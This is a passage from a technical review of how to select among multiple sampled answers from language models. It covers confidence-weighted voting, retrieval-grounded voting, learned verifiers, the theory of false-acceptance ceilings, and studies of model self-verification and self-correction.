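The score is high when one option has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low log-probabilities, which the minus sign turns into large positive numbers. With k = 2, a split of 99% and 1% gives 2.3, while an even split gives 0.7.

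DeepConf then averages the token scores over a sliding window, typically of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. A candidate's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest tenth of its window averages, or the average over its final 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence often drops around words such as "wait" and "however", and that errors may follow.

### Picking one answer or weighting the votes

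A system can return the candidate with the highest score, or it can take a vote that gives more weight to candidates with higher scores. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark where an agent answers hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, made eight runs per question. Retrieval grounding, the other score in the table, measures how well the text of an answer matches the documents the agent found.

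| Rule | Accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Average single run | 59.2% | 0% |
| Run with the highest DeepConf score | 60.7% | 5% |
| Plurality vote | 67.3% | 29% |
| Run with the highest grounding score | 69.3% | 37% |
| Vote weighted by DeepConf | 70.0% | 39% |
| Vote weighted by grounding | 74.0% | 54% |
| Oracle | 86.7% | 100% |

The same DeepConf scores recovered 39% of the headroom when used to weight votes, but only 5% when used to pick one run. Picking fails whenever a wrong run has the highest score. Suppose five of the eight runs give the correct answer with scores of at least 6.5, but a wrong run has the highest score, 7.0. A weighted vote still selects the correct answer, because its total is at least 32.5 and the wrong answer's is 7.0.

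A larger pool gives more chances for a confident wrong answer to be ranked first. When the pool grew from four runs to eight, the accuracy of picking by DeepConf fell from 61.5% to 60.7%, while that of the weighted vote rose from 65.2% to 70.0%.

Weighted voting also has a limit, for the same reason as plain voting. With many samples, an answer's total weight becomes proportional to p(a) × w(a), where w(a) is the average weight of the samples that give it. On the question where 30% of samples give the correct answer and 40% give a wrong one, the correct answer wins only if its average weight is more than a third higher than the wrong answer's. Weights that differ by a few percent can change the result only when the vote is close.

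Kang and colleagues' results on MATH show the same pattern. With 64 samples from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First readable answer | 49.1% |
| Highest average log-probability | 52.0% |
| Highest self-certainty | 56.7% |
| Plurality vote | 63.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 64.1% |

The last rule ranks the N candidates by self-certainty and gives the candidate at rank r a weight of (N − r + 1)^p. At p = 0 this is an ordinary vote, and as p grows it approaches picking the top candidate. With five candidates and p = 1, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A correct answer at ranks 1 and 2 then beats a wrong answer at ranks 3 to 5 by 9 to 6, although it has fewer votes.

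The best p rose from 0.5 with 8 samples to 1.2 with 64. Kang and colleagues recommend tuning it on a small validation set, which requires some labels. Even the best setting scored only 0.7 points higher than the plain vote.

Choosing the answer whose samples had the highest average self-certainty gave 46.9% accuracy with 8 samples and only 32.9% with 64, well below the accuracy of a single sample. Averaging ignores how often an answer appears, so a wrong answer that appears once can be chosen if its score is high. Adding up the scores instead gave 63.5%.

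Fu and colleagues tested a third option: discarding the lowest-scoring candidates before a weighted vote. They drew 512 samples per question and covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark, six of which are in the table. HMMT is another mathematics competition for students.

| Model and benchmark | One sample | Vote | Vote weighted by mean confidence | Weighted vote among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
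| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting the vote by mean confidence changed its accuracy by at most 0.4 points in each of the 14 combinations. Keeping only the 10% of candidates with the highest confidence in their final 2,048 tokens raised accuracy in 11 combinations and lowered it in 3, for an average gain of about 2.3 points. The losses came on questions where wrong answers had high confidence, so the filter removed more of the correct ones. Keeping the top 90% was safer but usually made little difference.

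Filtering on confidence can also reduce computation. DeepConf can stop generating a candidate as soon as the confidence of one window of tokens falls below a threshold, which it sets from 16 complete solutions to the same question. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this used 84.7% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 samples, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the vote.

Studies conflict on whether confidence scores help in choosing among generated programs. Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty beat a single answer at temperature 0 on LiveCodeBench, but Choi and Li found that it cut accuracy on HumanEval from 69.9% to 55.5%. They may not have tested the same score, because Choi and Li describe self-certainty as choosing the lowest negative log-likelihood, which does not match Kang and colleagues' formula.

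### Why confidence misleads in search agents

A search agent adds each document it finds to the text that the model reads. When the model copies a name from a document, the name gets a high probability because it already appears in that text. The probability reflects how predictable the copying was, so a name copied from an irrelevant document can score as high as the right one.

Kook and colleagues call this copy inflation. In a sample of Tongyi-DeepResearch's runs, copied tokens had an average log-probability 0.50 nats higher than other tokens, which makes them about 1.6 times as likely. The median run copied 93% of its content words. Copying pushes the scores of all runs on a question closer together. Even on questions where all eight runs were wrong, the average DeepConf score was 87% of its highest level.

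Two experiments support copying as the cause:

- Kook and colleagues removed the documents and had the model score the same answers again. Copied tokens lost 0.221 nats on average, about twice as much as the others.
- They also recomputed DeepConf without the copied tokens. The scores usually spread out again, but they became worse at separating correct runs from wrong ones in nine of ten tests.

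The second result suggests that a simple correction to the confidence score won't fix the problem.

Retrieval-grounded voting takes its weights from the documents instead. For each run, it finds the document that shares the most words with the final written answer, ignoring common words such as "the". The run's weight is the share of the answer's distinct words that appear in that document. These weights can differ much more than confidence scores. In one question about a film, a single run gave the correct title, *Last Christmas*, and three gave *Crazy Rich Asians*. The correct run had a DeepConf score of 7.53 and the wrong ones scored between 7.54 and 7.96, so weighting by confidence could not overturn the majority. The correct run's grounding weight was 0.115, while the wrong runs had at most 0.028 each, so the correct title won.

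That advantage was largest on questions where only one or two of the eight runs were correct. The grounded vote solved 84.4% of these 122 questions, compared with 49.2% for the vote weighted by DeepConf. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the grounded vote matched or beat both the plain vote and DeepConf.

The size of the benefit is less certain than those results suggest. In Kook and colleagues' main results for Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, a single run scored 51.6%, the grounded vote 71.1% and the oracle 74.2%, so the vote recovered 86% of the headroom, compared with 54% in the comparison of picking and weighting above. The two sets of results seem to come from different runs.

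The choice of formula also matters. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the same agent reached 80.6% with the standard grounding score and 79.6% with a plain vote, but between 70.9% and 73.8% with five other measures of word overlap. On BrowseComp-Plus, all six measures beat the plain vote with this agent.

A grounded answer can also be wrong. In the main BrowseComp-Plus results, at least one run was correct on 616 questions, and the grounded vote missed 26 of these. In 24 of the 26, a wrong run had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion. The score also needs enough text to compare. When the prompt required gpt-oss-120b to answer with only a name, the grounded vote did no better than DeepConf, at 53.3%.

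If every run searches the wrong documents, voting can do worse than a single run. Kook and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and a document collection that did not cover them. A single run averaged 59.6%, the plain vote 58.7% and the DeepConf vote 58.0%. The grounded vote reached 60.0%, a negligible gain over a single run.

### Classifiers that read a model's internal states

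Token probabilities are only the final output of a much larger calculation. At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token, along with attention weights that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built a small classifier, Gnosis, that uses these hidden states and attention weights to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, without changing the language model.

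Gnosis compresses the final layer's hidden states and the attention weights from all layers to a fixed size, whatever the length of the answer. One part of the classifier summarises the hidden states, another summarises the attention weights, and the classifier combines the two into a score between 0 and 1. It has about 5 million parameters and takes about 25 milliseconds per answer. An 8-billion-parameter reward model took 930 milliseconds on answers of up to 12,000 tokens and 2,465 milliseconds on answers of up to 24,000 tokens.

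Ghasemabadi and Niu measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the results were:

| Score | Competition mathematics | TriviaQA (factual questions) | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
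| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, sometimes scored higher than Gnosis. It scored 0.90 on the same TriviaQA answers. On mathematics answers from the larger gpt-oss-20b, it scored 0.92 and Gnosis scored 0.85.

Like other trained verifiers, Gnosis needs labelled answers for training, but it may not need new ones for every model. A version trained on Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.93 on mathematics answers from a closely related model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model itself. This result doesn't show that Gnosis would transfer to an unrelated model or a new kind of question.

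Like Landesberg's overall correlations, a high AUROC over a whole benchmark does not show that a classifier can choose well among answers to the same question. Testing Gnosis as a selector would require comparing its scores for correct and wrong answers within each question.

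## How good must a verifier be to match the oracle?

A verifier that accepts or rejects answers can match the oracle only if it never accepts a wrong one. If it accepts wrong answers at any fixed rate, accuracy has a ceiling that more sampling cannot raise, and the ceiling is lowest on hard questions. A verifier that gives graded scores can do better, but only if almost all the answers with the very highest scores are correct.

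### The accuracy of an accepted answer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers (the true acceptance rate) and 30% of its wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 are correct, and the verifier accepts 180 of them. It also accepts 240 of the 800 wrong ones, so 180 of the 420 accepted candidates, or 43%, are correct.

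In general, if p is the chance that one candidate is correct, t the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate:

accuracy of an accepted answer = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The formula does not depend on the number of candidates. Drawing more makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but the share of accepted answers that are correct stays at 43%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact success rate for a system that draws N candidates and returns a random accepted one, failing if there is none. The rate is the 43% ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate, here 0.42. This gives 18% with one candidate, 40% with five and 42.7% with ten. Oracle selection reaches 20%, 67% and 89% for the same numbers of candidates, and approaches 100% as N grows.

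This calculation assumes that candidates are independent once the question is fixed, and it applies to one question at a time.

Rejecting correct answers does less damage if the system can keep sampling. A verifier is called sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. A sound verifier that accepted only 9% of correct answers would eventually reach 100%, though it would need about 56 candidates on average before accepting one. False rejections do more harm when there are few candidates. Iyengar analysed a coding agent on the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, with a language model as the verifier. With a single attempt per issue, discarding the fixes the verifier scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

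### Why false acceptances matter most on hard questions

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies an answer's odds of being correct by t/f. In the example, t/f is 3, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4. A multiplier that is more than enough for an easy question barely helps on a hard one. The table keeps t at 90%.

| Chance that one candidate is correct | Accuracy if f is 30% | Accuracy if f is 3% | Highest f that allows 90% accuracy |
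|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 99% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | 10% |
| 20% | 43% | 88% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 14% | 61% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 3% | 23% | 0.1% |

Large pools help the oracle most on questions where correct answers are rare, which are also the questions where an answer the verifier accepts is least likely to be correct. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a verifier with the same t must accept fewer than one in 1,100 wrong answers for half of its accepted answers to be correct. This is one reason pass@N can keep rising over thousands of samples while selection accuracy barely improves.

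Acceptance rates averaged over a whole benchmark can mislead, because t and f also vary with question difficulty. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges to predict the benefit of checking each GPQA answer nine times instead of once. With 64 candidates per question, the forecast based on average rates was for a gain of 10.0 points, and the forecast based on each question's own rates was for 4.6. The actual gain was 4.8.

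### Checking the same answer again

A verifier with a 30% false acceptance rate might have a 30% chance of accepting any given wrong answer on each check. Taking the majority of nine checks would then cut false acceptances to about 10% and raise the ceiling in the example from 43% to 72%. Or the verifier might accept the same 30% of wrong answers every time, in which case repeating the check would not lower the rate.

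Repeating the check can even lower the ceiling. If most checks accept a particular wrong answer, a majority vote will almost always accept it. Iyengar proves that the ceiling on a question falls exactly when repetition multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The eight judges came close to this on MATH500, where at least six of them accepted a third of all wrong answers. Going from one check to nine multiplied false acceptances by 1.05 and true acceptances by 1.03, and accuracy hardly changed.

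### Why a weaker model may never catch up

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether weaker models could match stronger ones by sampling until a program passed its tests. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems, as the verifier, and much larger test suites for the same problems to label programs as correct or incorrect. With an unlimited sampling budget, a model's accuracy is the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several weaker models, this share was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of sampling could close the gap.

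Some of the false acceptances came from gaps in the tests. In one task, a function had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Iyengar's analysis of the same data seems to show the opposite. The share of wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests rose with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because the accuracy of an accepted answer depends on p as well as f. If the tests accept every correct program, a model that is right 10% of the time with an f of 1.5% has a ceiling of 88%, while one that is right 90% of the time with an f of 31% has a ceiling of 97%. The stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, probably because they are subtler, but it makes far fewer of them.

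A developer should measure a verifier again when the model that writes the answers changes. With reward models, adjusting the threshold may be enough. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the larger Llama model's wrong answers than of the smaller one's. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more of the larger model's wrong answers.

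Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, returning an answer is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. With that penalty, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even when computation was treated as free. Most easy problems yield a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The best limit varied between models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why accuracy fell much faster for some than for others.

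### Why the top of the scale decides

Many verifiers give a score, which a developer turns into a verdict by setting a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both t and f. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, studied two ways to use a score. Rejection sampling draws candidates until one passes a threshold, while best-of-N draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues prove that p and the ROC curve fully determine the accuracy of both methods on a given question. As the threshold or N rises, both approach the same limit:

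limit = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Here k is the slope of the ROC curve at its origin, the ratio t/f at the strictest thresholds. When p is 20%, the limit is 43% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 36. The limit is 100% if some correct answers score higher than any wrong answer can.

AUROC does not reveal this limit. Suppose verifier A accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, while verifier B accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.8, counting ties as half. With p at 20%, and a random pick whenever the verifier accepts nothing, their results are:

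| Candidates | Verifier A | Verifier B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 10 | 43% | 75% | 89% |
| 50 | 43% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

With two candidates, AUROC and p alone determine accuracy, so the verifiers tie. With fifty, B nearly matches the oracle, while A stopped improving at a much smaller pool size. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, accuracy in large pools cannot be determined from results in small ones. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored GSM8K answers from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and the two verifiers gave equal accuracy with few samples but diverged as the number of samples grew.

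Choosing the top-scoring answer can work on one subject and fail on another. Iyengar picked the candidate with the highest combined score from Saad-Falcon and colleagues' panel of judges. Accuracy was 86% to 93% on MATH500, compared with about 81% for selection by accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA it was only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

### The correlation rule for graded quality

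Essays and summaries are judged on a scale of quality rather than as right or wrong. For such cases, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves that if a verifier's score has a correlation of r with quality, best-of-N selection achieves a fraction r of the gain that a perfect score would achieve.

The proof measures quality and score in standard deviations from their averages and splits quality into two parts:

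quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise

The verifier picks the candidate with the highest score. Because the noise is independent of the scores, it averages zero for the picked candidate, so that candidate's expected quality is r times the expected highest score. With ten candidates, the highest score averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect verifier therefore raises expected quality by 1.54 standard deviations, and one with r = 0.5 raises it by 0.77.

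The rule assumes that:

- quality and score follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution;
- candidates are independent draws from it;
- r is the correlation among candidates for the same question, not across a whole dataset.

More candidates can make up for a low r, but it takes many more. For very large N, matching a perfect verifier's pick from N candidates takes N^(1/r²) candidates, which is N⁴ at r = 0.5. This formula overestimates the number needed at ordinary values of N. For N = 4 and r = 0.5, it gives 256, while the exact calculation gives about 31.

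In Landesberg's results, GPT-5 as a judge had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and captured 21% of the headroom, which fits the rule fairly well. But the rule failed in both directions in Reddy M and Karmakar's own tests. Simple learned verifiers that ranked short synthetic programs had a correlation of about 0.50 but achieved only 0.32 of the quality that a perfect verifier achieved from 4,096 candidates. Language models that judged Python programs had a correlation of about 0.12 but achieved 0.74 with 32 candidates. The 0.74 probably overstates how well the judges did, because it is a ratio of total quality, not of the gain over a random pick, and a random pick from those programs was already fairly good.

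Selection depends only on the order of the scores, but ordinary correlation also depends on their spacing. Reddy M and Karmakar therefore replaced r with a rank-based measure and simulated selection using the actual spread of quality. The revised rule predicted the Python results with a median error of 4 points, compared with 79 for the original rule. For the synthetic programs, its error was still about 14 points.

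The normal model also cannot show picks getting worse as the pool grows, because with any positive r, a larger pool gives a better pick on average. Real verifiers can overrate some bad answers, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. In a smaller synthetic test, the average quality of the learned verifier's picks peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 out of 1 at 2,048, where a perfect verifier reached 0.83.

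### What outputs alone cannot settle

All of these results take the verifier's error rates as given. Measuring those rates requires labels, and without them a deeper problem appears.

Suppose a model gives the opening year of a small bridge as 1931 in three candidates and 1913 in two. Every training document that gives the date copied it from one old record. That record may be accurate, or its writer may have swapped two digits. The documents are the same either way, so the trained model, its answers and its token probabilities are the same too. A deterministic rule based only on those outputs makes the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A random rule that picks 1931 with probability q is right with probability q in one case and 1 − q in the other, so it can't beat 50% in both.

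Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available data cannot distinguish between two possible truths. The argument is weaker for mathematics, because the question itself determines the answer, so a rule that computes 17 × 23 needs no label. But a plurality vote uses only how many candidates agree on each answer, and a split of three to two can occur whether the majority is right or wrong.

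Every label-free rule therefore rests on an assumption that links outputs to truth:

| Rule | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Plurality vote | The correct answer is more common than any single wrong one |
| Highest confidence score | Among answers to the same question, the most confident one is correct |
| Retrieval grounding | The documents are accurate and the model read them correctly |
| Self-verification | The model accepts its correct answers more often than its wrong ones |
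| Several judges | The judges do not all make the same mistake |

### What the "Verification Tax" theorem covers

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) uses the same kind of argument to show that a model cannot measure its own calibration error without labels. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and 70% of its answers are correct, its calibration error is 0.2.

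The proof compares two possible worlds in which a model always reports 100% confidence. Its answers are all correct in one world, so its calibration error is 0, and all wrong in the other, so the error is 1. The questions, answers and confidences are identical in both, so any estimate made without labels is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. More computation doesn't help, and neither does using a second model as the judge if it sees only the same material. The bound is lower when the model is less confident. At 90% confidence, the calibration error is at most 0.9, so the bound falls to 0.45.

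The "tax" in the title concerns audits that do have labels. Wang proves that an auditor needs roughly 1/ε labelled answers to detect a calibration error as large as the model's error rate ε. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 100 labels, and the number grows as models improve.

Neither result concerns choosing among answers. A confidence score that is 30 points too high for every candidate still picks the same one. The theorem also describes a worst case, since it assumes nothing about how confidence relates to truth. In Wang's tests of three models on MMLU, a large set of academic questions, confidence predicted accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95, but it predicted the size of the calibration error much less well. The theorem rules out a label-free guarantee that a model's confidence is accurate, but good label-free selection may still be possible.

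### When checking is easier than answering

A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid without an answer key, even when filling the grid takes a long search. It confirms that the original clues are unchanged and that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. This check accepts every correct grid and rejects every wrong one, so it matches the oracle even if the model solves the puzzle only once in a million attempts. Proof checkers are similarly reliable, but test suites are only partly so.

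Some hard problems have no such check. A chess player can confirm at once that a move is legal, but confirming that it is the best move may take as much analysis as finding it.

Nothing in a factual question such as "Who wrote this book?" shows whether a proposed name is right. A model without access to documents has to check the name against the same memory that produced it. It may still recognise the right name when it could not recall it, as people often do.

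Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this with 150 invented facts that no model could have seen, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact and trained eight open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on those sentences. At each stage, they asked the models to supply the missing answer, confirm a correct statement and reject a false one.

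- The models learned to check facts before they could produce them. With enough training, the two abilities usually converged, though one small model, Phi-4 Mini, never closed the gap.
- When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the originals collapsed. The ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.
- When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both versions as correct.

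The last result is a problem for selection. If a verifier accepts an outdated answer as readily as the current one, t equals f for that pair, and acceptance doesn't help identify the right answer. This may be common, because new facts rarely come with a statement that the old ones are wrong. Davidson and colleagues found signs of it in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they tested the models on weekly music charts. Both models were worse at rejecting the wrong song for a chart position if that song had held the position a week earlier or later.

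They also compared how well these models knew share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor check answers about the most obscure facts, but could do both for well-documented ones. They were better at checking answers than producing them only for facts between these extremes. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve overall accuracy at either task.

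Basketball scores from around 2013 fell in that middle range. GPT 5.4 produced the correct score 50% of the time, and it accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of false ones. By the acceptance formula, 87% of its accepted answers would be correct. But Davidson and colleagues made the false scores by altering real ones, and did not test selection among the model's own answers. A model may accept its own mistakes more often than it accepts altered scores, which would raise f and lower the 87% figure.

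## Can a model tell whether its own answer is right?

A model can only partly tell whether its own answer is right. Models usually rate their correct answers higher than their wrong ones, but they also accept many of their own mistakes, especially when they lack the knowledge a question requires. In one recent test, two models that chose among their own answers to competition problems recovered 36% and 43% of the headroom.

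### The probability that an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested a simple form of self-verification. They had a language model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model gave to the word "True".

The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They answered trivia questions, solved arithmetic and word problems, completed programming tasks, and filled in the missing last words of passages. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's P(True) helped separate correct answers from wrong ones, and the answers it rated above 50% were more accurate than its answers overall. Larger models were better at judging their answers, and Kadavath and colleagues suggested that judging improves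 faster with size than answering does. If that pattern continued, the oracle gap should shrink as models improve.

The worked examples mainly improved calibration, which matters little for selecting an answer. Showing the model many of its own answers before asking about one of them also improved its judgments, probably because it could compare that answer with the others.

Models were worse at judging their own answers because they tended to rate those answers as plausible. This is expected, since a model usually samples a wrong answer only if it gave that answer a fair probability.

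Small chat models are poorly calibrated on this test. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tried it on ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average calibration error on their three benchmarks was between 0.27 and 0.37. For the same answers, changing only the language of the true-or-false question shifted the error by up to 0.04. Chat training may be part of the reason for the poor calibration, since Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature.

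### Gains that came from the labels

By 2023, several papers had reported that models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on labels. In the standard procedure, a model answers a question, reviews its answer, and uses the review to answer again. Two of the earlier papers had used the label to stop this loop as soon as the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds, with and without using labels to decide when to stop.

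| Model and benchmark | First answer | Labels decide when to stop | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

When labels determined which answers to revise, accuracy could only rise, because the model never revised a correct answer. Self-correction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 89.7% under this rule, but guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so a program that switched to an untried option whenever the label marked an answer wrong would reach 87.9% in two rounds.

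When asked to review its answers without labels, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than to correct a wrong one. Accuracy fell much more on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant and the request for a review may push the model towards another option.

The wording of the review prompt mattered more for weaker models. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on which of three review prompts was used. GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0%, a loss of one to three questions out of 200.

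Other reported gains disappeared in fairer comparisons. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, but a plurality vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. On a writing task, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved these into the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

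Self-correction includes a selection problem, because each round requires a choice between the old answer and the new one. Choosing with labels never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but the models of 2023 often chose wrongly when they had to choose without labels.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models do much of their checking before they give an answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) helps explain why earlier models did so little of this. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest example, the mistake was that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected it in the user's message, but when it appeared in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

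Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Self-Correction Bench tests whether models correct a mistake placed in their own answer as often as the same mistake placed in the user's message. The "blind spot" is the percentage drop in accuracy when the mistake is in the model's own answer. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is in the user's message, but 28% when it is in its own answer, has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct the mistake but didn't do so unprompted.

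Training data seems to cause much of the blind spot. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in training examples for chat models. The median was zero per example in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning on only 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

These figures come from inserted mistakes, and the effect on natural ones is much smaller. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A selector should still present each candidate in a fresh user message, but this is unlikely to expose most of the mistakes. The inserted-error tests also don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, the problem Huang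 and colleagues found.

Reasoning training has raised pass@1, but it may have made a second check less useful. A reasoning model already checks its work before giving a final answer, which leaves fewer easy mistakes for another check by the same model to find.

### Eight attempts at 86 problems

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain measured self-selection directly. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash each answered 86 AIME problems eight times, then used its own judgment to pick an answer. AIME answers are whole numbers, so it is clear which ones match the key.

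GPT-5.4-mini's pools contained a correct answer for 47 of 86 problems (54.7%), and the model picked a correct one for 36 (41.9%). It recovered 36% of the headroom between single-sample accuracy and oracle selection, which implies that a single sample was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. A plurality vote did not solve the selection problem either, which Jain links to the variety of answers in the pools.

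A single-sample accuracy of 35% on AIME is low for a recent model. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 91.8% on the 2025 exam in tests by Fu and colleagues. Jain may have allowed the model little reasoning or used harder problems. Either way, the result may not carry over to models that solve most of the exam.

Jain also claims that the gap widens as models become more capable, the opposite of what Kadavath and colleagues' trend would suggest. Jain bases this on the stronger of two models having the larger gap in percentage points, but the models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides ability. The sample is also small. GPT-5.4-mini's gap is 11 problems, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 21 percentage points, so a difference of a few problems between the models could easily be chance.

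The size of the gap depends on the headroom as well as on the model's judgment. If two models each recover 40% of their headroom, the one with 20 points leaves a gap of 12 and the one with 10 points leaves a gap of 6, though they judge equally well. The share of headroom recovered is therefore a better measure of self-verification than the gap. A real test of the trend would need many models from the same family.

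### Why wrong answers get through

A model that checks its own answers tends to err by accepting wrong ones. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then each check its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted between 68% and 76% of their wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

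The odds of a verification error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of correct ones would produce this ratio: (0.70/0.30) / (0.04/0.96) = 56. The ratio mainly reflects how rarely the verifier rejects an answer, and it doesn't prove that the model can't detect its own mistakes. A verifier that accepted every answer would have an infinite ratio. By the acceptance formula, acceptance by the verifier in this example would raise an answer's chance of being correct from 50% to 58%.

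Jin and colleagues then looked for the cause.

- They hid the first answer and had the model solve the problem again, in case seeing the answer had biased it. Of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8% became correct. In 76% of cases the model repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it.
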